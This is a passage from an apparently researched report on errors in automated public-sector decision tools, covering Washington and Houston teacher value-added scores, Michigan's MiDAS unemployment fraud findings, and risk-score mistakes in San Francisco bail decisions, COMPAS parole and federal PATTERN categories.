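Davis told the Post that the idea of tying teachers' evaluations to test scores "needs to be junked". Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, objected to judging teachers by "whatever pops out of a black box". The National Council on Teacher Quality replied that without value-added scores the district would rely more on another black box, "what goes on inside principals' heads", where errors are harder to catch. It also credited the district with disclosing the error on its own.

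The council has a point about principals, whose impressions of a lesson can't be rerun and compared the way a faulty program's results can. The coding mistake is also little evidence about whether correctly calculated value-added scores measure good teaching, but it is relevant to whether a district should dismiss people based on a calculation it does not check. The district deserves credit for its candour, but it could disclose the error only because Mathematica had found and reported it. Kamras's public statement did not explain how Mathematica found the error or how long after the ratings went out, though both were among Davis's questions.

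The union did not get what it wanted. Mathematica also calculated the next year's scores, with only minor changes to the method and the same 35 percent weight, according to *Measuring Teacher Value Added in DC, 2013-2014 School Year* (Isenberg and Walsh, 2014). The district left value-added scores out of its 2014–15 ratings, but the reason given in that year's DC Public Schools guidebook was a change of standardised test.

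Another contractor, Truenorthlogic, made a much more widespread mistake in Buffalo, New York. Education Week's *Buffalo Teacher Evaluations Scored Incorrectly* (2015) reported that the company's calculation error had given 45 percent of the city's teachers wrong ratings. The errors, which the company said had made scores too low, affected teachers who taught more than one grade and had to meet several sets of learning objectives. This suggests that the fault lay in how the company combined the sets. Like the wage averaging behind Michigan's false fraud findings, these errors occurred in a calculation that ran before any official looked at the result.

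### The Houston ruling

Teachers in Houston, Texas, sued over the same weakness and did not have to prove that any particular score was wrong. From 2011 to 2015, the Houston Independent School District rated teachers with EVAAS, a value-added program made by the software company SAS. The program compared the test-score growth of a teacher's students with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories.

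The district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it defined effectiveness by these scores. It maintained that it had not dismissed anyone on low scores alone, but Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith found otherwise in the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas. He cited letters in which the district based terminations on a lack of student progress or growth, as measured by value-added scores.

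The Houston Federation of Teachers and several of its members sued in 2014. Their strongest argument relied on an older rule of the region's federal appeals court that a public school must explain a teacher's dismissal in enough detail for the teacher "to show any error that may exist". SAS treated its scoring program as a trade secret and withheld it from both the district and the teachers. The district admitted that it neither verified nor audited the scores and that no teacher could reproduce one. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores either, although he had seen far more of the code than a teacher could.

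Smith separated the question of whether the scores measured good teaching from the question of whether SAS had calculated them correctly, from the right data and with properly tested software. The argument in Washington had often mixed the two. The second question decided the claim about fair procedure, and Smith concluded that teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation of their EVAAS scores". In *Loomis*, which Smith cited as a related case, Wisconsin's highest court had been satisfied that a defendant could check the answers that went into a risk score, but Smith required that the person affected also be able to challenge the arithmetic.

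Washington's teachers were somewhat better off than Houston's because Mathematica published its equations. The equations showed what the program was supposed to do, but the mistake was in the programming, so even a teacher who understood the whole technical report could not have found it without the code and the data.

In his opinion of 4 May 2017, Smith let the claim about fair procedure go forward and ruled for the district on other parts of the lawsuit. The two sides settled that October. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores that the teachers could not independently test or challenge, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs, according to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*. The Houston union's president, Zeph Capo, said this ended such dismissals in practice because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's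 standard.

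## Unemployment fraud findings in Michigan, 2013 to 2015

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency found tens of thousands of people guilty of fraud using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a $47 million program. The agency later reviewed 62,784 of these findings and reversed about 70 percent. It published separate reversal rates for findings the computer had made alone and findings an investigator had also handled. These rates are a poor measure of how many errors the investigators caught.

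### From a flag to a seized tax refund

Under Michigan law, a person who received too much in benefits has committed fraud only if the overpayment resulted from an intentional and material misrepresentation or omission. MiDAS had no means of judging intent, as Judge David Lawson explained in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*. He described a process with five steps:

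1. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported each quarter with the benefits a person had claimed, going back six years. It flagged people who had both in the same quarter. Staff could also open a case, for example after an employer objected to a claim.
2. The program sent the claimant a questionnaire. One question asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information. The other asked why the claimant had felt entitled to benefits, and offered eight answers, including "I needed the money".
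3. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 days by post. If they did not reply, a set of if-then rules called logic trees produced a finding of intentional fraud. The rules produced the same finding for anyone who answered that they had needed the money, or that someone else had filed or reported for them, even if they had denied giving false information.
4. MiDAS issued one notice about the overpayment, another about the fraud, and a list of the sums due. The penalty was twice the overpayment if that was under $500, and otherwise four times.
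5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS demanded payment with interest of 1 percent a month. It then sent requests to seize tax refunds, and the agency could also take money from wages.

Many claimants had stopped receiving benefits long before the questionnaire arrived. Those who had chosen online correspondence got a generic email that told them to check their account and did not mention fraud. The agency kept sending letters to addresses even after earlier mail had been returned. An earlier version of the questionnaire had warned that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding, but the new one did not. Some claimants were also careless. Patti Jo Cahoo, who later sued, admitted that she had regularly deleted the agency's emails.

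The agency wrote the logic trees, and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, turned them into software. A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, had advised the agency to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a fraud determination", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*. CSG had recommended that MiDAS suggest a decision for an examiner to review, rather than make the decision itself. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval.

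MiDAS did what the agency had programmed it to do, as did the detention tool that ICE rewrote in New York. In Michigan, however, the legislature had defined fraud, and the agency's rules did not test whether a case met that definition. A fraud finding against someone who had made an honest mistake was therefore a system error.

### How averaging created false discrepancies

The agency asked employers to break down each quarter's pay by week. When an employer did not, MiDAS divided the total equally among the 13 weeks, a practice known as income spreading.

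Suppose a claimant earns $800 a week for the first six weeks of a quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. Dividing the $4,800 in earnings by all 13 weeks gives about $369 a week.

| Weeks | Actual weekly pay | Weekly pay after averaging | Claimant's honest report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six weeks of work | $800 | $369 | No claim for benefits |
| Seven weeks without work | $0 | $369 | $0 |

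The claimant truthfully reports no pay for seven weeks, but the averaged record makes it look as if they hid $369 a week, or about $2,585 in total.

Averaging made a claimant's earnings look identical from week to week. In 2015 the agency told another claimant, Khadija Cole, that she had earned $733.45 in every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014, and that it had overpaid her $362 in each. The overpayment came to $4,706 over 13 weeks, and the penalty was $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud in a consent judgment during her bankruptcy, so her case does not prove that the averaged wages were false. A salaried worker's real pay could also be identical every week, but the identical figures were a reason to ask for payslips before finding fraud.

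Lawson accepted averaging as a way to investigate a possible overpayment, but he wrote that a fraud finding based only on a conflict with averaged wages was "neither fair nor impartial".

A claimant's reported wages could also differ from the employer's figures because the claimant had averaged them. Theresa Martin's part-time job paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment as her weekly income. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, and MiDAS found fraud without any human review. According to Northern Express' *Unemployed and Under Attack* (2016), Martin had collected $2,000 in benefits and the state demanded $9,000. When an administrative law judge, who hears appeals against the agency's decisions, finally took up her case, the charges were dismissed almost immediately.

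### The 85 and 44 percent comparison

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of the review that ended in August 2017. The review covered findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that led to a fraud penalty and that the claimant did not appeal. The counts of reversed and upheld findings below are calculated from the agency's rounded percentages.

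| Who handled the case | Findings reviewed | Reversal rate | Reversed, about | Upheld, about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 | 6,000 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 | 12,600 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 | 18,700 |

The table shows that the agency withdrew about 9,900 fraud findings in cases that an investigator had handled, so an investigator's involvement did not always prevent a wrong finding.

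The lower reversal rate among cases that investigators handled does not show that they halved the error rate, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random. The computer could finish a case most easily when the claimant had not replied. In 2015 the US Department of Labor found that most of the intentional misrepresentation cases it reviewed had been decided on the claimant's failure to reply. Michigan's later review overturned every finding made on that basis. If the computer-only group contained more of these cases, its reversal rate would have been higher even if investigators had caught no errors.

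The table also leaves out people whom investigators cleared at the time, because the review covered only people who had received a fraud penalty. The 44 percent would be the same whether investigators had dismissed 20,000 false flags before any penalty or none. Without the number of false flags dismissed, nobody can work out what share of the computer's errors investigators caught.

The division into two groups is uncertain. The computer-only group makes up 64 percent of the findings in the table, but the agency had earlier estimated that only about 14.8 percent of all fraud findings from the period might have come from "auto-adjudication". Lawson noted that the parties used this term inconsistently. The agency's witness said that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk, but according to the log, the software moved her case from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed"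 within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

The agency said that in most of the reversed fraud cases, claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. These claimants were wrongly labelled as fraudsters and penalised, but they may still have owed the original overpayment.

The upheld findings may also be wrong, because the agency was reviewing its own work. In a case described by the Michigan Court of Appeals (2022), a claimant named Scott received notices in June 2017 that said only that there was no basis to reconsider.

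The review also left out 4,955 cases that claimants had taken through the appeals process. Appeals often brought out facts that the agency had not seen, so these cases may have differed from the rest. It is unclear how including them would have changed the gap between the two groups.

Adding the appealed cases to the 62,784 gives 67,739, one fewer than the 67,740 "individuals" in Lawson's opinion. He was probably counting cases, because the agency said its total represented 49,910 people.

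### Where the 93 percent figure came from

Michigan Public's *State review* reported in December 2016 that 93 percent of the state's unemployment fraud findings were wrong. The figure came from a first batch of reviews, in which the agency examined 22,427 of 53,633 flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

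That batch consisted of computer-only findings, which had an overall reversal rate of 85 percent. If the final 40,195 includes the whole batch, about 13,200 of the other 17,768 computer-only findings must have been reversed, or about 74 percent. The first batch therefore had a higher reversal rate than the rest, perhaps because the agency reviewed the weakest findings first. The 93 percent is accurate for that batch but overstates the reversal rate for MiDAS findings as a whole.

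An even earlier check had a similar result. In 2015 the agency took 8,500 flagged cases back from backlogged administrative law judges and gave them to its staff to review. FOX 17 (2015) reported that the staff had reviewed 7,328 and confirmed fraud in 582, about 8 percent.

### What the investigators had in front of them

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published that May, breaks down the first 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement:

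| Reason for reversal | Share | Cases, about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% | 4,950 |
| The agency reached the claimant and learned something new | 15% | 1,030 |
| Information arrived after the original decision | 7.5% | 520 |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% | 340 |
| A judge had sent the case back | 0.5% | 30 |

In the largest group of cases, the investigator had an average wage instead of the actual wage for each week. The employer's payroll could have provided an independent check, but the agency said it was often difficult to get employers to provide a weekly breakdown. During the review, the agency reversed these findings unless an employer supplied one. In many of the 4,950 reversals, therefore, there was no proof either way of whether the claimant had worked in the weeks in question. The original investigators could also have declined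 to find fraud when payroll data was missing, but the agency's practice was to rely on the average.

This breakdown and the agency's August statement that most reversals involved a real overpayment could both be correct, although they seem to conflict. If averaging caused 72 percent of the roughly 9,900 reversals in the investigators' group, it caused about 7,100, or 16 percent of the reversals in both groups combined. Most of the computer-only reversals could have had a different cause.

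Some investigators also worked from incomplete files. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, describes records that were lost in the move from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe. In May 2014, CSG reported that the original documents behind converted earnings cases were "often no longer available". Faxed forms went into a separate archive that MiDAS could not read. A judge reversed a fraud finding against Nathan Gazza of Marquette because his faxed reply had never been processed.

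The agency's own records contained other clues. In October 2014 the agency sent Michelle Davison a questionnaire at an address in Flint. A later notice sent there came back undelivered in November, and in December she phoned and gave the address of a homeless shelter. The agency did not resend the questionnaire, and in January 2015 it found her guilty of fraud. A claims examiner, Chris Corey, later swore that he had made the decision and that his manager had approved it. Davison could not remember exactly when she had moved, but the returned letter and the new address were good reasons to doubt that she had seen the questionnaire. She won a late appeal in 2017.

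Corey and his manager may have trusted the system too much, but the rules also pushed them towards a fraud finding. Lawson wrote that staff who made fraud decisions used the same logic trees as the software, which required a fraud finding when a claimant did not reply. An examiner who followed the trees would reach the same result as the software, however carefully they read the file.

Michigan is therefore only partly a case of officials missing a system's errors. The 40,195 computer-only findings do not qualify, because no official made a decision. Some of the other 22,589 may resemble Arkansas, where the assessor could not change the result. Where investigators had a real choice, automation bias may have influenced them, but reversal rates cannot distinguish it from obedience to the rules. Distinguishing the two would require a record of how staff responded to both correct and incorrect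 outputs, like the one researchers later obtained for child-welfare screening in Pennsylvania.

### Warnings and the end of automatic findings

Administrative law judges began blaming MiDAS for wrong findings within seven months of its launch. In April 2014 Judge Winston Wheaton threw out a fraud finding against Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, and attributed it to "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". Kester had truthfully told the agency that he had quit his job, and the agency's representative conceded at the hearing that Kester had committed no fraud.

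Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, it is unclear whether he gave this advice to Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in April 2014, or to her predecessor. Moffett-Massey testified that, apart from occasional minor problems, the system "did what we thought it was to do".

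FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. That month a group of claimants sued in federal court in *Zynda v. Arwood*. In August Moffett-Massey had the automatic fraud decisions switched off because staff had told her that the system was finding fraud too often. They had noticed this across many cases, and it would have been hard to see in any one of them.

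From then on, the agency said, only trained staff decided whether a claimant had committed fraud. When a Labor Department official told Moffett-Massey in September that an automated system may not make fraud determinations, she replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations. The department formally concluded in November that Michigan had violated federal law. It objected to findings made without staff assessing intent, to overpayments based on averaged wages, and to questionnaires that gave people little chance to explain themselves. Michigan later passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

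### Penalties, refunds and lawsuits

Penalties of four times the overpayment turned modest sums into large debts. The agency demanded $7,095 from Cahoo for benefits it said she should not have received, plus a penalty of $28,380. It reversed her fraud finding in 2017, after she had filed for bankruptcy. The state fund that receives penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature used $10 million of it to help balance the budget.

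The agency said in August 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Among the cases involving staff that had been reviewed by that May, it owed money in only 13 percent of the reversed fraud findings. In many of the others, it had not collected any of the penalty. The state had also dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017).

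In a February 2017 settlement of the *Zynda* lawsuit, the state agreed to review the computer-generated findings and to give people notice and a chance to respond before collecting money. The agreement also ended income spreading, Bridge Michigan reported.

Claimants sought damages in a separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, which began in 2015. A state appeals court dismissed it in 2017 because it had been filed too late. In April 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court revived it, but only for people whose money the state first collected on or after 9 March 2015. The court ruled in July 2022 that they could seek damages from the state, and the two sides reached a settlement that October, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022).

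Cahoo and four other claimants sued agency officials and contractors in federal court. Judge Lawson found "strong evidence" that MiDAS's procedures had failed to meet basic standards of fairness, but he refused to let the five represent everyone affected, partly because the amount of human involvement had varied from case to case. The lack of a clear line between computer and staff decisions also makes the two reversal rates hard to interpret.

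The federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that the officials could be sued if, as the claimants alleged, the agency had cut off benefits without notice or a hearing. But by 2023 the evidence showed that the agency had accused the four remaining claimants of fraud after their benefits ended, had sent them notices, and had taken money only months or years later. The court therefore granted Moffett-Massey and Geskey immunity without deciding whether the notices were adequate, according to the opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw). Claims against two contractors were still pending then.

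### Later audits and a new system

In April 2016 the state's Auditor General found that the agency needed to do more to obtain and consider supporting information before concluding that claimants had given false information. The auditor gave this finding its most serious rating.

Unpursued fraud became a larger concern during the Covid-19 pandemic. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential's report on an audit published in December 2023, the agency recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations between January 2020 and December 2022 and closed 72.7 percent of them, partly through rules in MiDAS. In the auditors' samples, investigators made no attempt 70 percent of the time to identify who had filed fraudulent claims. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023), a response to an earlier audit, blamed many of the pandemic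 problems on confusing federal guidelines and "a dysfunctional technology system".

In November 2022, the state chose the consulting firm Deloitte to replace that system, at a projected cost of more than $78 million over ten years, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace aging computer system* (2022). In *Employers can get an early look at UIA's upcoming computer system* (2025), the agency promised the benefits functions of the replacement, called MiUI, for summer 2026, along with "robust anti-fraud protections". The project fell behind schedule, and the agency shut down its services for a week in November 2026 to move claimants' records, launching the full system on 9 November. Briscoe (2026), in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*, reported that MiUI completely replaces the old system, and that officials want it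 to automate routine work so that staff can spend more time on complicated claims.

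## Wrong answers in risk scores for bail and parole, 2016 to 2017

Lamonte Mims, a 19-year-old on probation for a felony, came before Judge Sharon Reardon in San Francisco on 11 July 2017, a week after police arrested him for possessing a gun. The judge, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer all had a score that estimated the risk of releasing him before trial. The score was too low because someone had wrongly answered no to a question about earlier jail sentences. Reardon released Mims with conditions. Five days later he took part in a robbery in which his accomplice shot and killed Edward French, a 71-year-old photographer.

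### Nine factors and a public points table

The score came from the Public Safety Assessment, a points table that the Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed from 1.5 million cases in about 300 jurisdictions. The foundation offers it free to any court system. San Francisco adopted it in May 2016 (Skog and Lacoe, 2021, *Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in San Francisco*).

The assessment estimates how likely a released defendant is to miss a court date, to be arrested for a new crime, and to be arrested for a new violent crime. In most places, staff look up the answers in local databases, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which publishes the tool's manuals. The points below are from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), so they were public when Mims went to court.

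| Factor | Failure to appear | New criminal activity | New violent crime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age at arrest | 0 | 2 if 22 or younger | 0 |
| Current offence is violent | 0 | 0 | 2, plus 1 if 20 or younger |
| Another charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 for a conviction of either kind | 1 | 1 for a conviction of either kind |
| Earlier felony conviction | Counted above | 1 | Counted above |
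| Earlier violent convictions | 0 | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed court dates, past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | 0 |
| Missed court dates, longer ago | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

The first two totals each convert to a level from one to six. A total of four or more in the last column produces a "violence flag". For new criminal activity, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) converts no points to level 1, one or two points to level 2, three or four to level 3, five or six to level 4, seven or eight to level 5, and nine or more to level 6. The weights were the same in 2016, so the conversion probably was too.

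A hypothetical 20-year-old defendant with another charge pending and one felony conviction gets 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 points for new criminal activity, which is level 4. If the defendant has also served a jail sentence, the correct total is 8, which is level 5. The results for missed court dates and violence do not change, because an earlier jail sentence adds no points to either.

A mistaken no makes most people who have been to jail look one level safer than they should, because the two missing points would raise their level for new criminal activity by exactly one. It makes no difference for people who already have nine or more points without those two.

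### From a score to a recommendation

Whether a difference of one level matters depends on local policy. San Francisco gave its judges a recommendation as well as the scores. *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool* (Lum, Boudin and Price, 2020) describes the procedure. Staff first looked for certain serious charges, such as murder, robbery or carjacking, and for a violent charge combined with a violence flag. Either led directly to "release not recommended".

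For everyone else, staff looked up the levels for missed court dates and new criminal activity in a grid. The grid had four possible results:

- release with court reminders
- release with reminders and two phone calls a week
- "assertive case management", which meant reporting four times a week, at least twice in person
- release not recommended

A few other charges, including arson and offences involving the use of a weapon, then raised the result by one step. A violence flag also raised it by one step when the current charge was not violent.

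A defendant at level 2 for missed court dates and level 3 for new criminal activity got the least restrictive recommendation. A one-level error mattered only where neighbouring squares of the grid held different recommendations. Errors in the Washington teachers' ratings also mattered at the boundaries.

Mims's score of six put him in the grid's orange zone, which meant release with conditions, according to KTVU's *Twin Peaks killing raises questions on computer program that evaluates inmates*. The missing jail sentence would have added two points and put him in the red zone, which meant no release. KTVU did not specify which score was six, but it must have been a points total, because the converted scales stop at six and two more points could not be added. If it was the total for new criminal activity, Mims's level should have been 5 instead of 4, the same shift as in the invented example.

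### How the jail sentence went missing

The ninth question on the form was whether Mims had served time under an earlier sentence. ABC7 News reported that he had spent three months in jail for violating probation on a burglary conviction in San Mateo County.

Staff probably entered the "no", although ABC7 News also reported that Mims "responded" no, as if he had filled in the form himself. Nancy Rubin, who ran the San Francisco Pretrial Diversion Project, the nonprofit that scored defendants for the sheriff, told NPR that her staff had apparently entered the wrong data after someone miscalculated how many days Mims had spent in jail (KPBS, *Did A Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute To This San Francisco Man's Murder?*). The tool's rules also suggest that staff supplied the answer. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), a later edition than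 the one in force in 2017, assessors must use only official records, not anything the defendant tells them.

Rubin wrote to the head of the San Francisco Superior Court promising to retrain staff, with a focus on "the various ways sentences to jail may appear on RAP sheets", which are records of a person's arrests and convictions. Her promise suggests that the assessor had the right document and misread it. NBC Bay Area's *Victim's Sister Blames Judge for Releasing Suspect* gives a slightly different account, citing unnamed sources who said that someone had left out Mims's custody records. In both accounts, the points table worked properly but produced a wrong score because the information entered was wrong.

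Critics also attacked the table. Tony Ribera, a former San Francisco police chief, objected that three violent offences counted the same as ten, and KTVU reported that being on probation did not affect the score and that carrying a gun counted for less than using one. These complaints are about the rule, while the missing two points were a system error even by its supporters' standards.

### What the courtroom could have checked

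Rubin said that her organisation gave the court its assessments in a much larger packet that included the defendant's criminal history and rap sheet. Someone who compared the ninth answer with the rap sheet could have found the contradiction.

The error may have been hard to see. If Rubin's staff needed retraining to recognise a jail sentence on a rap sheet, a judge or lawyer with many cases could have missed it too. The form also contained no obvious inconsistency, because people convicted of a felony can receive probation without going to jail. Checking the ninth answer was much harder than reading Denise Green's licence plate, because it meant interpreting a record that someone whose job was to interpret it had just misread.

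The error also favoured the defendant. The safeguard in *Loomis* relied on defendants to dispute wrong answers, and it could not work here because a defendant has no reason to dispute an answer that helps him. In Mims's case, the prosecutor, Ryan King, had the strongest reason to look for the error. According to the transcript quoted by KTVU, King told Reardon that he had reviewed the assessment and that it "appears to take into consideration all of the materials in my file". He asked that Mims, if released, report at least four times a week at first, which the recommended assertive case management already required.

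Reardon heard a lawyer say that the score matched his file, though he had every reason to find fault with it. She therefore had better grounds for trust than Sergeant Kim, who had relied on a colleague's silence.

It is hard to tell whether the judge missed the error through automation bias. The evidence was available and she acted on the wrong recommendation, so her case fits the definition better than the teacher ratings did. But she may have been relying on King more than on the score. She may also have read the rap sheet and known that Mims had been to jail, without realising that the form had left it out. The court declined to discuss the case with NPR.

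Eric Siddall, a Los Angeles prosecutor and vice president of his union, argued that judges find it very hard to go against such a tool "because it's couched in science". That may be true of some judges, but nothing in the quoted exchange suggests that Reardon wanted to detain Mims and felt unable to, and King had not asked her to detain him.

### The assessors' letter and the limits of the error

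According to ABC7 News, French's sister, Lorrie French, said she had received a letter from the head of the pretrial project to the judges. She said the project head wrote that the project would not have recommended release if the assessment had been correct. This agrees with KTVU's report that the correct score fell in the red zone.

The letter concerns the recommendation, but the judge, Reardon, made the decision. She could have released Mims even if the recommendation had been to hold him, and he might have got out before 16 July in some other way. No one can know what his accomplice, Fantasy Decuir, would have done without him. The evidence shows only that a correct score would have made his release that day less likely, perhaps much less likely. French's partner, Brian Higginbotham, understandably went further and said French had died over "a one point error on a math test".

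Probably nobody would have discovered that the score was wrong if Mims had never broken the law again. Police identified Mims and Decuir after the pair robbed two tourists on 28 July, and officials were recalculating the score in August. Max Szabo, a spokesman for the district attorney, confirmed the miscalculation, and Sheriff Vicki Hennessy called the agencies together to work out what had gone wrong. Both defendants received life sentences without the possibility of parole in 2024, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Fantasy Decuir and Lamonte Mims Sentenced to Life* (2024).

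The error may not have been unusual. Another spokesman for the district attorney, Alex Bastian, told NPR that his office felt the calculations had "not been done accurately on many occasions". He gave no numbers, and it is unclear whether the office already believed this when King vouched for the assessment in July. Bastian and the public defender, Jeff Adachi, still preferred risk scores to cash bail. Adachi called the tool imperfect but better than holding people because they could not pay.

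### Checks that would have missed the wrong answer

Lum and colleagues come closest to an outside check on San Francisco's assessments from this period. They obtained scanned forms from the public defender's office, matched 1,916 of them to court records, and wrote a program to reproduce the recommendations. The program gave the same recommendation as the form in 97.4 percent of cases. Nearly all the differences were in one square of the grid, for defendants at level 5 for missed court dates and level 4 for new criminal activity. That square required a further judgement, and Lum and colleagues believe staff interpreted the instructions differently.

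The researchers were studying criminal charges, so they took the two six-point scores from the forms as given. The 97.4 percent is therefore not an accuracy rate for the answers. A form with Mims's mistake would have passed their test, because his recommendation followed correctly from his incorrect score.

Their main finding concerned other errors, which hurt defendants. In about 27 percent of cases, the tool recommended stricter supervision than it would have if it had counted only the charges that ended in a conviction. Police choose the charges when they book someone into jail, and the judge receives the assessment before prosecutors have decided which charges to pursue. This report does not treat those recommendations as system errors, because the tool was designed to use booking charges and police had booked people on them. But news outlets are much less likely to report that someone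 was held in jail because of an inflated charge than that someone was wrongly released.

The tool's publishers have since tightened the rules. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2022) strictly prohibits calculating scores by hand, "to avoid human error". Software prevents arithmetic mistakes, but it would still use a wrong answer in the score if someone entered "no" for Mims's jail sentence. Two other requirements would do more to catch such an error. Every report must show the person's result on each of the nine factors, which a judge can compare with the rap sheet, and each jurisdiction must keep checking that its scores are accurate.

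### Glenn Rodríguez and a score with secret weights

Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner at Eastern Correctional Facility in upstate New York, found a mistake in his score from COMPAS, the same commercial program that had scored Loomis. The parole board used COMPAS, and it refused him parole in 2016 despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), a New York Times opinion article opposed to secrecy in criminal justice software, attributes the refusal to his high score.

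Rodríguez found that one of the inputs was wrong. Because the weights were secret, he could not show how much the wrong input had raised his score, and he could not persuade anyone to correct it. In 2017 he returned to the board with the same score and argued for parole despite it. The board granted parole, and he left prison in mid-May.

The two hearings need separate treatment:

- **2016.** The article implies that he worked out what had gone wrong after the refusal. If so, the board relied on a score with a wrong input that nobody had pointed out. This would be an unnoticed error. Whether the commissioners could have noticed depends on which input was wrong and whether his prison file contradicted it, and the article specifies neither.
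- **2017.** Rodríguez knew about the error, but it is unclear whether the board did. According to the article, he argued for release despite the score "instead of challenging the result". If he told the commissioners about the wrong input, they knew of an error that they had no means of weighing. If he did not, they may have missed it a second time. In either case, they released him, so the high score did not decide the outcome.

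Even the 2016 hearing only partly qualifies as a case. The input was wrong, but nobody calculated the correct score, so the error could have changed the score a lot or not at all. The board also released him a year later with the score unchanged, which weakens the claim that the score caused the refusal. Something else must have differed between the hearings, perhaps his arguments, the commissioners or the further year he had served.

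In the Public Safety Assessment, a wrong answer about an earlier jail sentence changes the total for new criminal activity by two points but doesn't change the total for missed court dates. Anyone can check this because the foundation published its table of weights. Without the table, a defendant could have proved that the answer was wrong but not known whether it made any difference.

Rodríguez found a wrong answer, as the *Loomis* court expected defendants to do, but he also needed someone willing to act on it. Publishing the weights could have helped him. A simpler remedy was to enter the correct answer and run the program again, which would have shown the board what difference the error made without revealing the formula. But a second run would not have allowed anyone to check the arithmetic, which the judge in the Houston teachers' case thought fairness required.

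Open weights did not prevent San Francisco's mistake either. They made it possible to work out within weeks how much a wrong answer had mattered, but only after someone had found it. Researchers later used Maryland's sentencing worksheets, another points system with public rules, to measure the effect of such errors across thousands of cases.

### Federal prisoners in the wrong category

Federal prisons had a larger problem with PATTERN, a tool that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. Congress ordered its creation in the First Step Act of 2018, which lets prisoners earn time off by taking part in approved programmes. An independent review of the data and code found discrepancies in how the tool scored, coded and specified its risk factors, which the Justice Department disclosed in January 2021, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation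 of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024).

The department corrected typing errors in the published scoring forms but postponed recalculating the weights until a new version in December 2021. The next month, NPR reported in *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners*, carried by WUNC, that about 14,000 prisoners had ended up in the wrong risk category. It did not report how many of them the tool had rated too high and how many too low. Most criticism of PATTERN concerned a separate problem, that it overestimated the risk of general reoffending for Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners compared with white ones.

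The category affects how soon a prisoner can leave. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of successful participation, and those who stay at minimum or low risk earn another five. Over a year, the extra credit comes to about two months. On the version of the scale adopted in 2022, a man is low risk for general reoffending at 39 points and medium risk at 40, so a one-point error can change his category.

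Staff seem to have had little or no discretion over the category. According to the National Institute of Justice, the total of all the item values determines the category. Entering the facts did not give staff authority to reject the result. It is unclear whether prison officials could override the category in practice. If they could not, the 14,000 errors resemble Arkansas's home-care cuts more than the Mims case. The fault was in the scoring rules, so even an official who could override the category would have needed to recheck the tool's development to find it.

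*Federal Prisons* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that only about 75 percent of a recent group of 57,902 new prisoners had received their first risk assessment on time. It also found mistakes in the data on who had taken part in programmes. Prison officials attributed these mistakes to data entry, and the report did not link them to wrong risk categories.

### San Francisco checks 22 assessments

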